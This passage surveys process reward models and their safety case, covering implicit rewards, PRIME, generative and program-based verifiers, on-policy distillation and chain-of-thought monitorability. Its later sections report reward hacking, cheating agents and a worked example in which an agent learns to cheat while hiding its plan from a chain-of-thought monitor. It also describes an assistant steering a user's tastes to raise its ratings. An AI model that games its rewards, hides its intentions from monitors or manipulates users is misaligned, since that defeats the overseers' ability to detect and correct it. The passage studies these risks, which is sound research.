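An implicit PRM learns only from whether final answers were right, yet it gives a reward for every token. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of a language model. One stays fixed as the reference model. They train the other so that the reward for a solution y,

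r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the text of the solution, and β is a constant, 0.05 in their experiments.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the solution's reward is the total of one term per token:

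r(yₜ) = β × log(π(yₜ | earlier text) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier text)).

Suppose the policy has written "18 ÷ 6 =" in the baker problem. If the reference model gives the wrong token "4" a probability of 0.10 and the trained model gives it 0.02, that token's reward is 0.05 × log(0.2), or −0.08.

The running total of these rewards also works as an estimate of value. Yuan and colleagues prove that after t tokens it equals

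qₜ = β × log(average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's continuations).

This average gives extra weight to successful continuations. With a very large β, it approaches the ordinary mean, which a soft Monte Carlo label estimates. With a β close to zero, it approaches the best continuation's reward, like a hard label. A β of 0.05 can be close to a hard label. For example, if successful continuations have a reward of 1 and failed ones 0, and the wrong division cuts the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.25, the running total falls only from 0.986 to 0.931.

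The formula holds for any trained model. It guarantees that the token rewards are consistent with the model's own reward for the whole solution, but that reward may be wrong.

The method takes much less computation than labelling steps. Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting step labels by the Math-Shepherd method takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM. Their implicit PRM was also better at choosing among 64 solutions to MATH problems than their own reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to its training did not improve it.

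### Updating the scorer during training

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward in a reinforcement-learning method called PRIME. The policy, the implicit PRM and the reference model all start as copies of the same fine-tuned model. In each round, the policy writes four answers to each of 256 problems, and a program checks them. PRIME drops problems that the policy solves too often or too rarely. It scores the tokens of the remaining answers with the implicit PRM and also updates that PRM on whether the answers were right. A token's advantage combines the implicit rewards from that token onward with the usual outcome advantage.

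The table compares PRIME with training on the outcome check alone, after 240 updates to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Test | Before training (%) | Outcome check only (%) | PRIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 30.1 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 32.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 35.4 | 40.3 |
| LeetCode | 21.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 |
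| LiveCodeBench | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Average | 28.8 | 36.9 | 41.0 |

PRIME did better than the baseline on six tests and equally well on the seventh. Unlike the Math-Shepherd experiments, this comparison uses a direct answer check as the baseline, so it is better evidence that step-level rewards can add something to the kind of training DeepSeek used. The size of the improvement is less certain because it depends on when one measures it. PRIME averaged 36.8% after 80 updates and 36.5% after 160, then jumped to 41.0%. Cui and colleagues also report that PRIME was 2.5 times as efficient as the baseline at reaching the same training reward.

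PRIME addresses several of DeepSeek's objections. It gives every token its own reward, so nobody has to decide where a step ends, and all the labels come from the answer check. The implicit PRM can also keep training on the policy's latest answers with little extra labelling. This continued training seems to matter, since a PRM that started from the fine-tuned model and kept training worked better than one trained beforehand on additional solutions.

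PRIME still has to train a second network about the size of the policy. It also can't detect bad reasoning that leads to a right answer, because its labels come only from answers. Reward hacking remains possible as well. Filler has an implicit reward of zero if the reward model and its reference model assign it equal probability, but PRIME subtracts the average token reward of the other answers, so filler can still gain if that average is negative. Keeping the answer check in the reward limits this problem. *VeriGate* (2026) treats the central problem for step rewards as how to add them to GRPO without losing the reliability of checked outcomes.

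Implicit PRMs are poor at finding errors. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of them, EurusPRM-Stage1 and EurusPRM-Stage2, averaged 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench, while Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5. The test may suit them badly, because an implicit reward measures progress towards a right answer, not whether a step is correct. A noisy reward can also be useful in training even if it can't locate the mistake in any one answer, because its errors partly cancel over many answers.

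### Verifiers that reason before scoring

A generative verifier writes out a check of each step before it gives a verdict. Any reasoning model can attempt this when prompted, but *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that open models were unreliable without further training. Changing a few words in the instructions could move the ProcessBench score by three or four points. Many checks also ended without a usable verdict, because the model repeated itself, ran out of tokens or began solving the problem from scratch.

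Fixing this took little data. The researchers had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 checks, covering about 8,000 step labels, that were short enough and matched the human label on every step. Fine-tuning reasoning models on these checks produced ThinkPRM, and even the 32-billion-parameter version took only 4.5 hours to train on one A100 chip. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same base models to output scores directly, using 712,000 labels.

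One example problem is to find the surface area of a block with a small cube cut from its corner. The solution includes the claim that the cut removes three faces and exposes three new ones. ThinkPRM generates a written check that first raises doubt about this claim, then works out which faces disappear and which appear, and finally accepts the step. A direct scorer would have to reach the same verdict without generating any written reasoning.

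ThinkPRM beat the direct scorers by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. It also chose better answers outside mathematics, with gains of 8 points in physics and 4.5 in programming. Those tests had only 86 and 200 problems, so the gains amount to about seven and nine problems. Step labels still mattered. Khalifa and colleagues also selected checks by whether the verdict on the last step matched the correctness of the final answer. This gave them 128,000 checks, but the resulting verifier was much worse than one trained on 65,000 checks selected by step labels.

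For each step, Zhao and colleagues' GenPRM writes an analysis and a short program, runs the program, and uses the output in its verdict. To make the training labels, the researchers sampled continuations and divided the success rate after each step by the rate before it. A step passes if this ratio, called relative progress, is at least 0.8. The wrong division in the baker problem would fail with a ratio of 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33, whereas a hard label would accept it. The researchers kept a solution only if these labels agreed with the verdicts of QwQ-32B, which left 23,000 training examples.

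| Scorer | ProcessBench, one check | ProcessBench, average of eight checks |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, same data, no written reasoning | 60.0 | |
| GenPRM 1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM 7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM 32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| Qwen's 72B PRM | 78.3 | |

The reasoning accounts for most of the gain over the 7B model in the first row. With eight checks, a version trained only on written analysis scored 78.8, compared with 80.5 for the full method. Building the training set took more computation than its small size suggests, because Zhao and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 solutions per problem and between 32 and 128 continuations per step.

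Written checks can also help the policy revise its work. After three rounds of revision guided by GenPRM, the average accuracy of two policies rose from 45.7% to 51.5%. When an ordinary reasoning model of the same size acted as the critic instead, the average reached 47.2%.

Generative verifiers weaken DeepSeek's objection about labels, because a good verifier can learn from a few thousand of them. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains such verifiers without ground-truth labels. But the solution still has to be divided into steps, which GenPRM does by making the policy number them. Khalifa and colleagues found that once ThinkPRM marks a step wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps wrong, which would be a problem when a policy corrects itself.

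The objection that step-level feedback takes too much compute is stronger for these verifiers. ThinkPRM's checks were mostly between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. At that length, checking the 5.3 million answers from the R1-Zero run once would mean generating 5 to 27 billion more tokens, and R1-Zero's long answers would probably need longer checks. It is also unclear whether a policy would learn to fool these verifiers, because both teams used them to choose, guide or revise answers, not as a reward in reinforcement learning.

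### Grading proofs and checking the grader

DeepSeek used a generative verifier as a training reward in November 2025. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade the argument in a proof, because a proof has no short answer to match. They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had mathematicians score a sample of model-written solutions. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.

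The verifier reads a proof, lists any problems and gives a score. Its reward is 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's, provided that it uses the right format. With this reward alone, the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the problems it lists. A second model, the meta-verifier, was therefore trained to rate whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by this rating raised the average quality of its analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. Some of that improvement may reflect the verifier learning what this particular model rates highly.

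The verifier then supplies the reward for a proof generator. The generator writes a proof and grades it in the same way, and its reward is

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − error in its own grade) × quality of its analysis.

The whole reward is zero if the format is wrong. The table shows the most that the generator can earn in several cases.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own grade | Highest possible reward |
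|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator receives a higher reward for reporting a mistake than for leaving it unreported, and the highest reward for correcting it before submitting the proof. Before this training, the generator tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find faults.

As the generator improves, its errors become harder to spot and the verifier needs new labels. Shao and colleagues produce these by running the verifier many times on each new proof and having the meta-verifier check every analysis that reports a problem. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no problems, the proof gets a score of 1. The researchers send unclear cases to experts or discard them. In the last two rounds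 of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

For the hardest competitions, the system kept a pool of 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and used the criticisms to write up to 512 revisions per round for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. The paper also reports that the generator beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems. This is weaker evidence because the generator had been trained to score well with the same verifier that graded those proofs.

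The method gives one score to the whole proof, which avoids having to define a step but also means it isn't a PRM in the strict sense. Although the verifier has to examine the reasoning, GRPO gives every token in a proof the same credit. DeepSeek also accepted much of the computational overhead it had objected to in PRMs, since it retrains the verifier between rounds and runs it many times per proof.

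### Steps that a program can check

*Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) proposes "verifiable process reward models" for structured reasoning, in which a fixed program checks the steps. This leaves the policy no neural scorer to exploit, but ordinary reasoning is difficult to put into a form that a program can check.

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) rewards the policy for true claims in its reasoning as well as for the right answer. It first trains the policy to write in a predictable format. Software then extracts each claim and compares it with known facts about the problem. The method adjusts the weight of each kind of claim according to how well the policy currently handles it. It works only where the developer knows the correct intermediate facts.

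Planning puzzles supply such facts automatically. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) uses puzzles written in a formal language that specifies the starting position, the legal moves and the goal. From each position, its software samples several moves and grades them with a planner that is guaranteed to find a shortest solution.

| Kind of move | Label |
|---|---|
| Illegal | 0 |
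| Legal, but the goal is now out of reach | 0.25 |
| The best continuation has to return to an earlier position | 0.5 |
| Legal, but not on any shortest route | 0.75 |
| On a shortest route | 1 |

In Sokoban, for example, where the player pushes boxes to targets, pushing a box into the wrong corner is legal but makes the puzzle unsolvable, so the move gets 0.25. Monte Carlo labeling could give the same score to a good move if the completer often failed to solve the puzzle from there.

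The software turned 14,714 puzzles into about 985,000 labelled steps on ordinary processors, without sampling continuations from a language model. Pisano and Navigli report that adding these steps to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd data substantially improved PRMs, especially outside mathematics. Their method removes errors from the labels, but the PRM trained on them is still a neural network that a policy could exploit.

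*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks steps directly with a logic solver as the model writes them. A language model splits each step into the facts it uses, any background assumptions and its conclusion, then translates them into formal logic. The solver tests whether the facts could be true while the conclusion is false; if not, the conclusion follows. When a step scores too low, the system sends the model an explanation of the failure and has it rewrite the step.

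With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy over eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, although accuracy on LogiQA fell from 61.9% to 54.6%. The share of steps that pass the solver also rose for most models, though partly because the search rejects steps that fail.

LogicTrack still relies partly on learned judgements, because language models translate the steps and decide whether the assumptions are acceptable. In the faulty baker solution, for example, the last line subtracts 3 bags from 18 rolls and concludes that the bags bring in $15. The solver will reject this conclusion if the translation includes only the subtraction. But if the translation also includes the 3 bags and the $5 price, the solver will pass the line, because $15 follows from those facts even though the stated reasoning is nonsense.

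Checking steps with a program best addresses DeepSeek's objections about labels and reward hacking, but it works for a narrower range of problems. It suits logic, planning and calculations with known intermediate values. A free-form mathematical argument must first be translated into a formal language, and many arguments in fields such as law or medicine have no agreed formal version.

### A teacher's score for every token

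On-policy distillation trains a small model, the student, with feedback from a stronger one, the teacher. In ordinary distillation, the student imitates text the teacher wrote. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* points out that the student then learns only in situations the teacher tends to reach, which may not include the student's own mistakes. In the on-policy version, the student writes the solution and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point.

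The reward for a token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

Suppose the student has written "18 ÷ 6 =" and gives "4" a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives it 0.01. The reward for writing "4" is log(0.02), or −3.9. If the student gives "3" a probability of 0.45 and the teacher gives it 0.98, the reward for writing "3" is +0.8. The average reward reaches its maximum of zero when the two models have the same probabilities. Researchers describe maximizing this average as minimizing the reverse KL divergence between the models.

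This is the same kind of log ratio as PRIME's implicit reward, except that the teacher replaces the model trained on answer checks. It needs no correctness labels, step boundaries or sampled continuations. The teacher only has to process the student's text, which is much faster than generating it. The feedback is also harder to exploit than an ordinary score, because the student gains nothing on average by going beyond the teacher's probabilities.

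But the reward measures agreement with the teacher, not correctness. Once the student has written "4", the teacher may assign high probability to "4 × $5 = $20", so the later steps get no penalty. If the teacher usually corrects such errors, the later steps do get a penalty. A blog post, *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, adds that when a model serves as its own teacher, some of the largest differences between teacher and student may be matters of style. It describes this signal as noisier and more biased than a checkable reward.

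Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that on-policy distillation brought a model to 70% on AIME 2024 in 1,800 GPU hours, about a tenth of the 17,920 that reinforcement learning took. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a post about a paper on the method's failures, mentions estimated savings of 50 to 100 times. Training the teacher takes additional compute, and a developer building the strongest model in the field may have no better teacher to use.

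The same post describes the token-level signal as brittle on long tasks. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that two conditions determine whether the method works. The student and teacher must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must do more than score higher on benchmarks: it must be able to do something the student hasn't already encountered in training.

In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team reported using on-policy distillation for its smaller Qwen3 models, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation* calls it a core technique for training language models after pretraining. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes adding it to the Miles training system, where developers can use the teacher's feedback alone or with GRPO or PPO. In a first test, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen student trained with no reward for correct answers picked up its teacher's shorter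 reasoning style without losing accuracy.

### Rewards for an agent's turns

An agent works in turns, and in each turn the model takes an action and receives a result. Developers can treat each turn as a step, so they don't have to decide where a step ends. The result, such as a passed test, a changed file or a web page that fails to load, may also provide evidence that isn't available for a step in a mathematical solution. Yang and colleagues list execution results and observable changes among the rewards that don't require human judgement of each attempt.

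These signals don't show whether a turn was useful. A search that finds nothing may have been the right move given what the agent had seen, and a successful edit may break something ten turns later. Yang and colleagues identify both this dependence on earlier decisions and the agent's incomplete view of its surroundings as central difficulties in tasks that take many turns.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the implicit reward to this setting. A turn's reward is β times the log of the ratio between the probability a trained model gives the action and the probability the policy gave it before its latest update. The model trains on pairs of attempts at the same task and learns to give the better attempt the higher total reward. If the totals are 0.8 and −0.4, it assigns the first attempt a 77% chance of being the better one. Because the method needs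 only a comparison, it can use partly successful results, whereas the paper describes PRIME as limited to right-or-wrong outcomes.

As with PRIME, all the information comes from the results of whole attempts, so if successful agents usually open an irrelevant file first, the model may learn to reward opening it. Labeling individual turns could correct this but would require a reliable judge. In the 2026 AgentProcessBench tests, even GPT-5.2-Thinking often failed to find an agent's first error. Penalties for faulty tool calls, like those MiniMax uses, are easier to apply but don't measure whether opening the file was useful.

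## Process supervision as a safety proposal

Some researchers wanted to supervise reasoning for safety reasons largely unrelated to accuracy on mathematics problems. They expected future AI systems to do work whose results people couldn't easily check, and thought it would be safer to train these systems on how they did the work than on how well the results scored. A later objection is that developers who reward a model's chain of thought may no longer be able to tell from it what the model is doing.

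### Ought's argument

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made the safety case for process supervision in 2022 at Ought, a research organization building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers adjust every part of a system to improve a measured result. At the other end, developers judge each step the system takes by whether it is the right thing to do, without looking at the result.

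One of their examples is reviewing the scientific literature to learn whether iron supplements will help or harm someone. Training on outcomes would require data on what happened to many people who took the advice. A process-based system would split the question into short tasks that make sense on their own, such as judging the quality of one trial, and people could demonstrate or assess each task.

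Stuhlmüller and Byun expected process supervision to make AI more useful for long-range questions, where data on outcomes are expensive or impossible to collect. They also expected it to make AI safer. A developer who trains on outcomes has to measure some stand-in for what people want, and for a capable enough system, compromising sensors or corrupting institutions may be an easier way to raise that measurement than doing the work. When developers train each component only for a role they understand, no component learns to raise the overall score.

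They conceded that outcome training is attractive, because training all the parts together for one score can almost always improve it. But the parts gradually lose their separate meanings. Computer vision and language processing had both moved from structured systems to end-to-end training, with much better results. A system made of thousands of separately sensible parts may also be no easier to check than one trained for a clear outcome.

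A PRM implements only part of this proposal, because it scores steps in text that a single large network writes. Uesato and colleagues caution that this text may not represent the network's internal reasoning, most of which happens in its activations. They also note that a person may score a step by the result it led to. Monte Carlo labels are based on results by design, so training a PRM on them is still outcome supervision in Ought's sense, as is training the implicit PRM in PRIME. The safety argument applies better to PRMs whose labels come from a person or model assessing the reasoning itself.

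### Tampering and the assignment of credit

Uesato and colleagues generally recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. For example, a developer can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring the power consumption and area of its designs. Process feedback would require people who know chip design in detail to judge each decision. Process feedback can therefore compete with outcome feedback in general only if people's understanding improves, perhaps with help from AI.

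The safety argument for process supervision concerns tampering, where a system influences its own feedback. In a hypothetical example, an assistant makes one suggestion today and another tomorrow, and the user rates each out of ten.

| Assistant's action today | Rating today | Rating tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest something that suits the user | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Steer the user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy | 6 | 9 | 15 |

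Training on total satisfaction favours steering. If each action receives only its own rating, steering gets 6 and scores below the better suggestion, because tomorrow's 9 is credited to tomorrow's action. The assistant might still steer the user, but training wouldn't favour steering for its later effect. This protection fails if the user doesn't notice the steering and rates it 8 today.

It also depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit. DeepMind's PRM experiment treated each step as a separate episode, so no step got credit for the scores of later ones. The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* adds later scores to each step's credit, as does MiniMax's method for agents. In the example, today's steering would then get a total of 15 again. So scoring every step is not enough to remove the incentive to tamper.

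Uesato and colleagues list this argument among the motivations that researchers had yet to test. They couldn't test it on GSM8K, because its word problems contain no user to influence. Their warning against generalizing from mathematics applies here too, because good results from checking answers in mathematics are limited evidence about tasks where bad behaviour can raise the score.

### The "negative alignment tax"

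An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer method. Lightman and colleagues worried that any such tax would discourage adoption of safer methods, because developers are under pressure to deploy the most capable model. They claimed that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it improves performance, and hoped this would lead more developers to use it.

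Lightman and colleagues used their PRM only to choose among finished mathematical solutions, so the experiment couldn't show whether step rewards make a policy more capable or its reasoning easier to understand. They didn't measure safety either, but argued that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas an outcome is only a proxy for good behaviour. They acknowledged that nobody knew how far their results would extend beyond mathematics.

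DeepMind did train policies, and it measured trace error, which is related to safety. Training on PRM scores neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt compared with training on ORM scores. Even training on final answers did little harm to the reasoning of a policy that had first learned from worked solutions. When an ORM chose the answer, that policy's trace error was 3.7%, about the same as the 3.8% for training and choosing with the PRM. Its final-answer error was slightly higher, at 14.2%. With majority voting, training on final answers raised trace error from 11.4% to 12.1%, but the rise wasn't statistically significant.

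Later training results don't settle whether the alignment tax is positive or negative. DeepSeek judged the benefit of its PRM too small to justify the extra computation, which amounts to a positive tax. VPPO, which uses a PRM only to find the first error, scored one or two points higher than GRPO. Both comparisons concern performance, and neither shows that the resulting policy was safer.

### The case against rewarding the chain of thought

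Once reasoning models began writing long chains of thought, developers could check that reasoning for signs of misconduct. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. OpenAI also says in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

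*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls monitoring a model's chain of thought a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They recommend using monitoring alongside other safety methods, because it will miss some misbehaviour, and ask developers to consider how their training decisions affect monitorability. Lightman and colleagues had treated the chain of thought as something to reward, whereas Korbak and colleagues value it for what it reveals, and rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable could make it less revealing.

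Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalizing a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide its intention and keep cheating.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a coding agent passes its tests 30% of the time by honest work and every time by cheating. A grader reads the chain of thought and gives no reward if it finds a plan to cheat, and it finds 90% of the plans that the agent writes down. The average rewards are then:

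- 0.3 for honest work
- 0.1 for cheating with a written plan
- 1 for cheating without a written plan

At first the penalty may work as intended, because honest work earns more reward than open cheating. But if the agent ever cheats without writing down its plan, that attempt earns the most reward, and training makes it more common. A monitor reading the chain of thought then finds fewer plans to cheat, although the agent is still cheating.

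OpenAI addressed this risk in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. OpenAI said that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and proposed initial guidelines. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. The report doesn't establish that every OpenAI training run already follows this recommendation.

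A PRM that rewards the chain of thought is an automated grader of this kind, so the guideline would rule out the use OpenAI described in 2023 as safer. It doesn't rule out using a PRM to choose among finished answers.

Keeping the grader away from the reasoning can be difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training. These exposures created a risk that the models learned to hide their reasoning, but the extent of any such effect would depend partly on whether the reward varied with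 the content of the reasoning.

### Validity, intentions and submitted work

The objection doesn't apply equally to every step score. It depends on what the grader penalizes and which text it reads.

| What the grader penalizes | Intended response | Another way to avoid the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A false step in a submitted proof | Correct the proof | Cover the gap with vague wording |
| A false step in the private reasoning | Reason correctly | Leave the step out |
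| A plan to cheat in the private reasoning | Stop cheating | Cheat without writing the plan |

The validity of a mathematical step depends only on what is written. "18 ÷ 6 = 4" is false regardless of what the network computed internally, and a policy that replaces the 4 with a 3 has fixed the error. An intention, however, is a property of the model's behaviour, and the text is only evidence of it. Deleting a sentence about cheating removes that evidence, but the model may still cheat.

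Grading validity could still make the reasoning less informative. If a PRM penalizes false starts, the policy might work out the answer without writing them down and then write a clean derivation. The 2025 finding about penalizing intentions doesn't show that this happens. The experiments with Math-Shepherd, PRIME and VPPO don't show it either, because they compared accuracy, not how much a monitor could learn from the reasoning. Researchers could test this by training the same policy with and without step scores and giving both versions opportunities to cheat.

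In the experiments of 2022 and 2023, the solution was also the model's only written reasoning, so grading one meant grading the other. Reasoning models write their private reasoning separately from the work they submit. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, for instance, grades a submitted proof. A proof has to convince a reader, so a developer has reason to penalize gaps in it, and the model can still make false starts in its private reasoning without losing reward. The separation is incomplete because the same network writes both texts, and habits learned in one could carry over to the other.

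DeepSeek's safety model for R1 evaluated the private reasoning as well as the final summary. This rewards a policy for keeping unsafe-looking material out of its reasoning, whether or not its behaviour changes.

### The danger in outcome rewards

A developer who avoids grading the reasoning still has to reward something, and rewarding outcomes can teach the wrong behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, since both behaviors earned the same reward.

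Outcome rewards can also reinforce deliberate exploits. OpenAI trained a coding agent to make all the unit tests pass in partly written software, and the agent discovered two reward hacks that affected nearly all of its training environments. This result is direct evidence of the danger that Ought and Lightman et al. had described, at least for tests with loopholes, but it doesn't show that step rewards would have prevented the hacks.

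OpenAI's 2026 guidelines try to remove the reward for such exploits without grading the reasoning. The Indian Express reports that they call for reviewing training data and adjusting graders to penalize models that try to exploit their test environments. The penalty has to depend on what the agent did, because if a monitor flags a plan in the chain of thought and the flag reduces the reward, the agent has the same incentive to hide the plan as if the grader had read it directly. A developer can more safely use the flag to find and fix the faulty test, so that the exploit is no longer rewarded.

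Even so, leaving the chain of thought ungraded may not keep it informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI studied two indirect measures of monitorability, which were how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how far it can control what it writes in one. Base models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and some architecture changes improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the chain. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor as they scale up. In September 2026, Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already reasoning less in visible text.

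For agents, a developer can apply process supervision to actions instead of reasoning. Uesato and colleagues define process feedback broadly enough to include this, and say they refer to reasoning steps only because GSM8K offers no other actions. For example, a grader could penalize a coding agent for editing a test file without reading its chain of thought. This would preserve part of Ought's proposal, but the grader would have to recognize a harmful action from the action alone.
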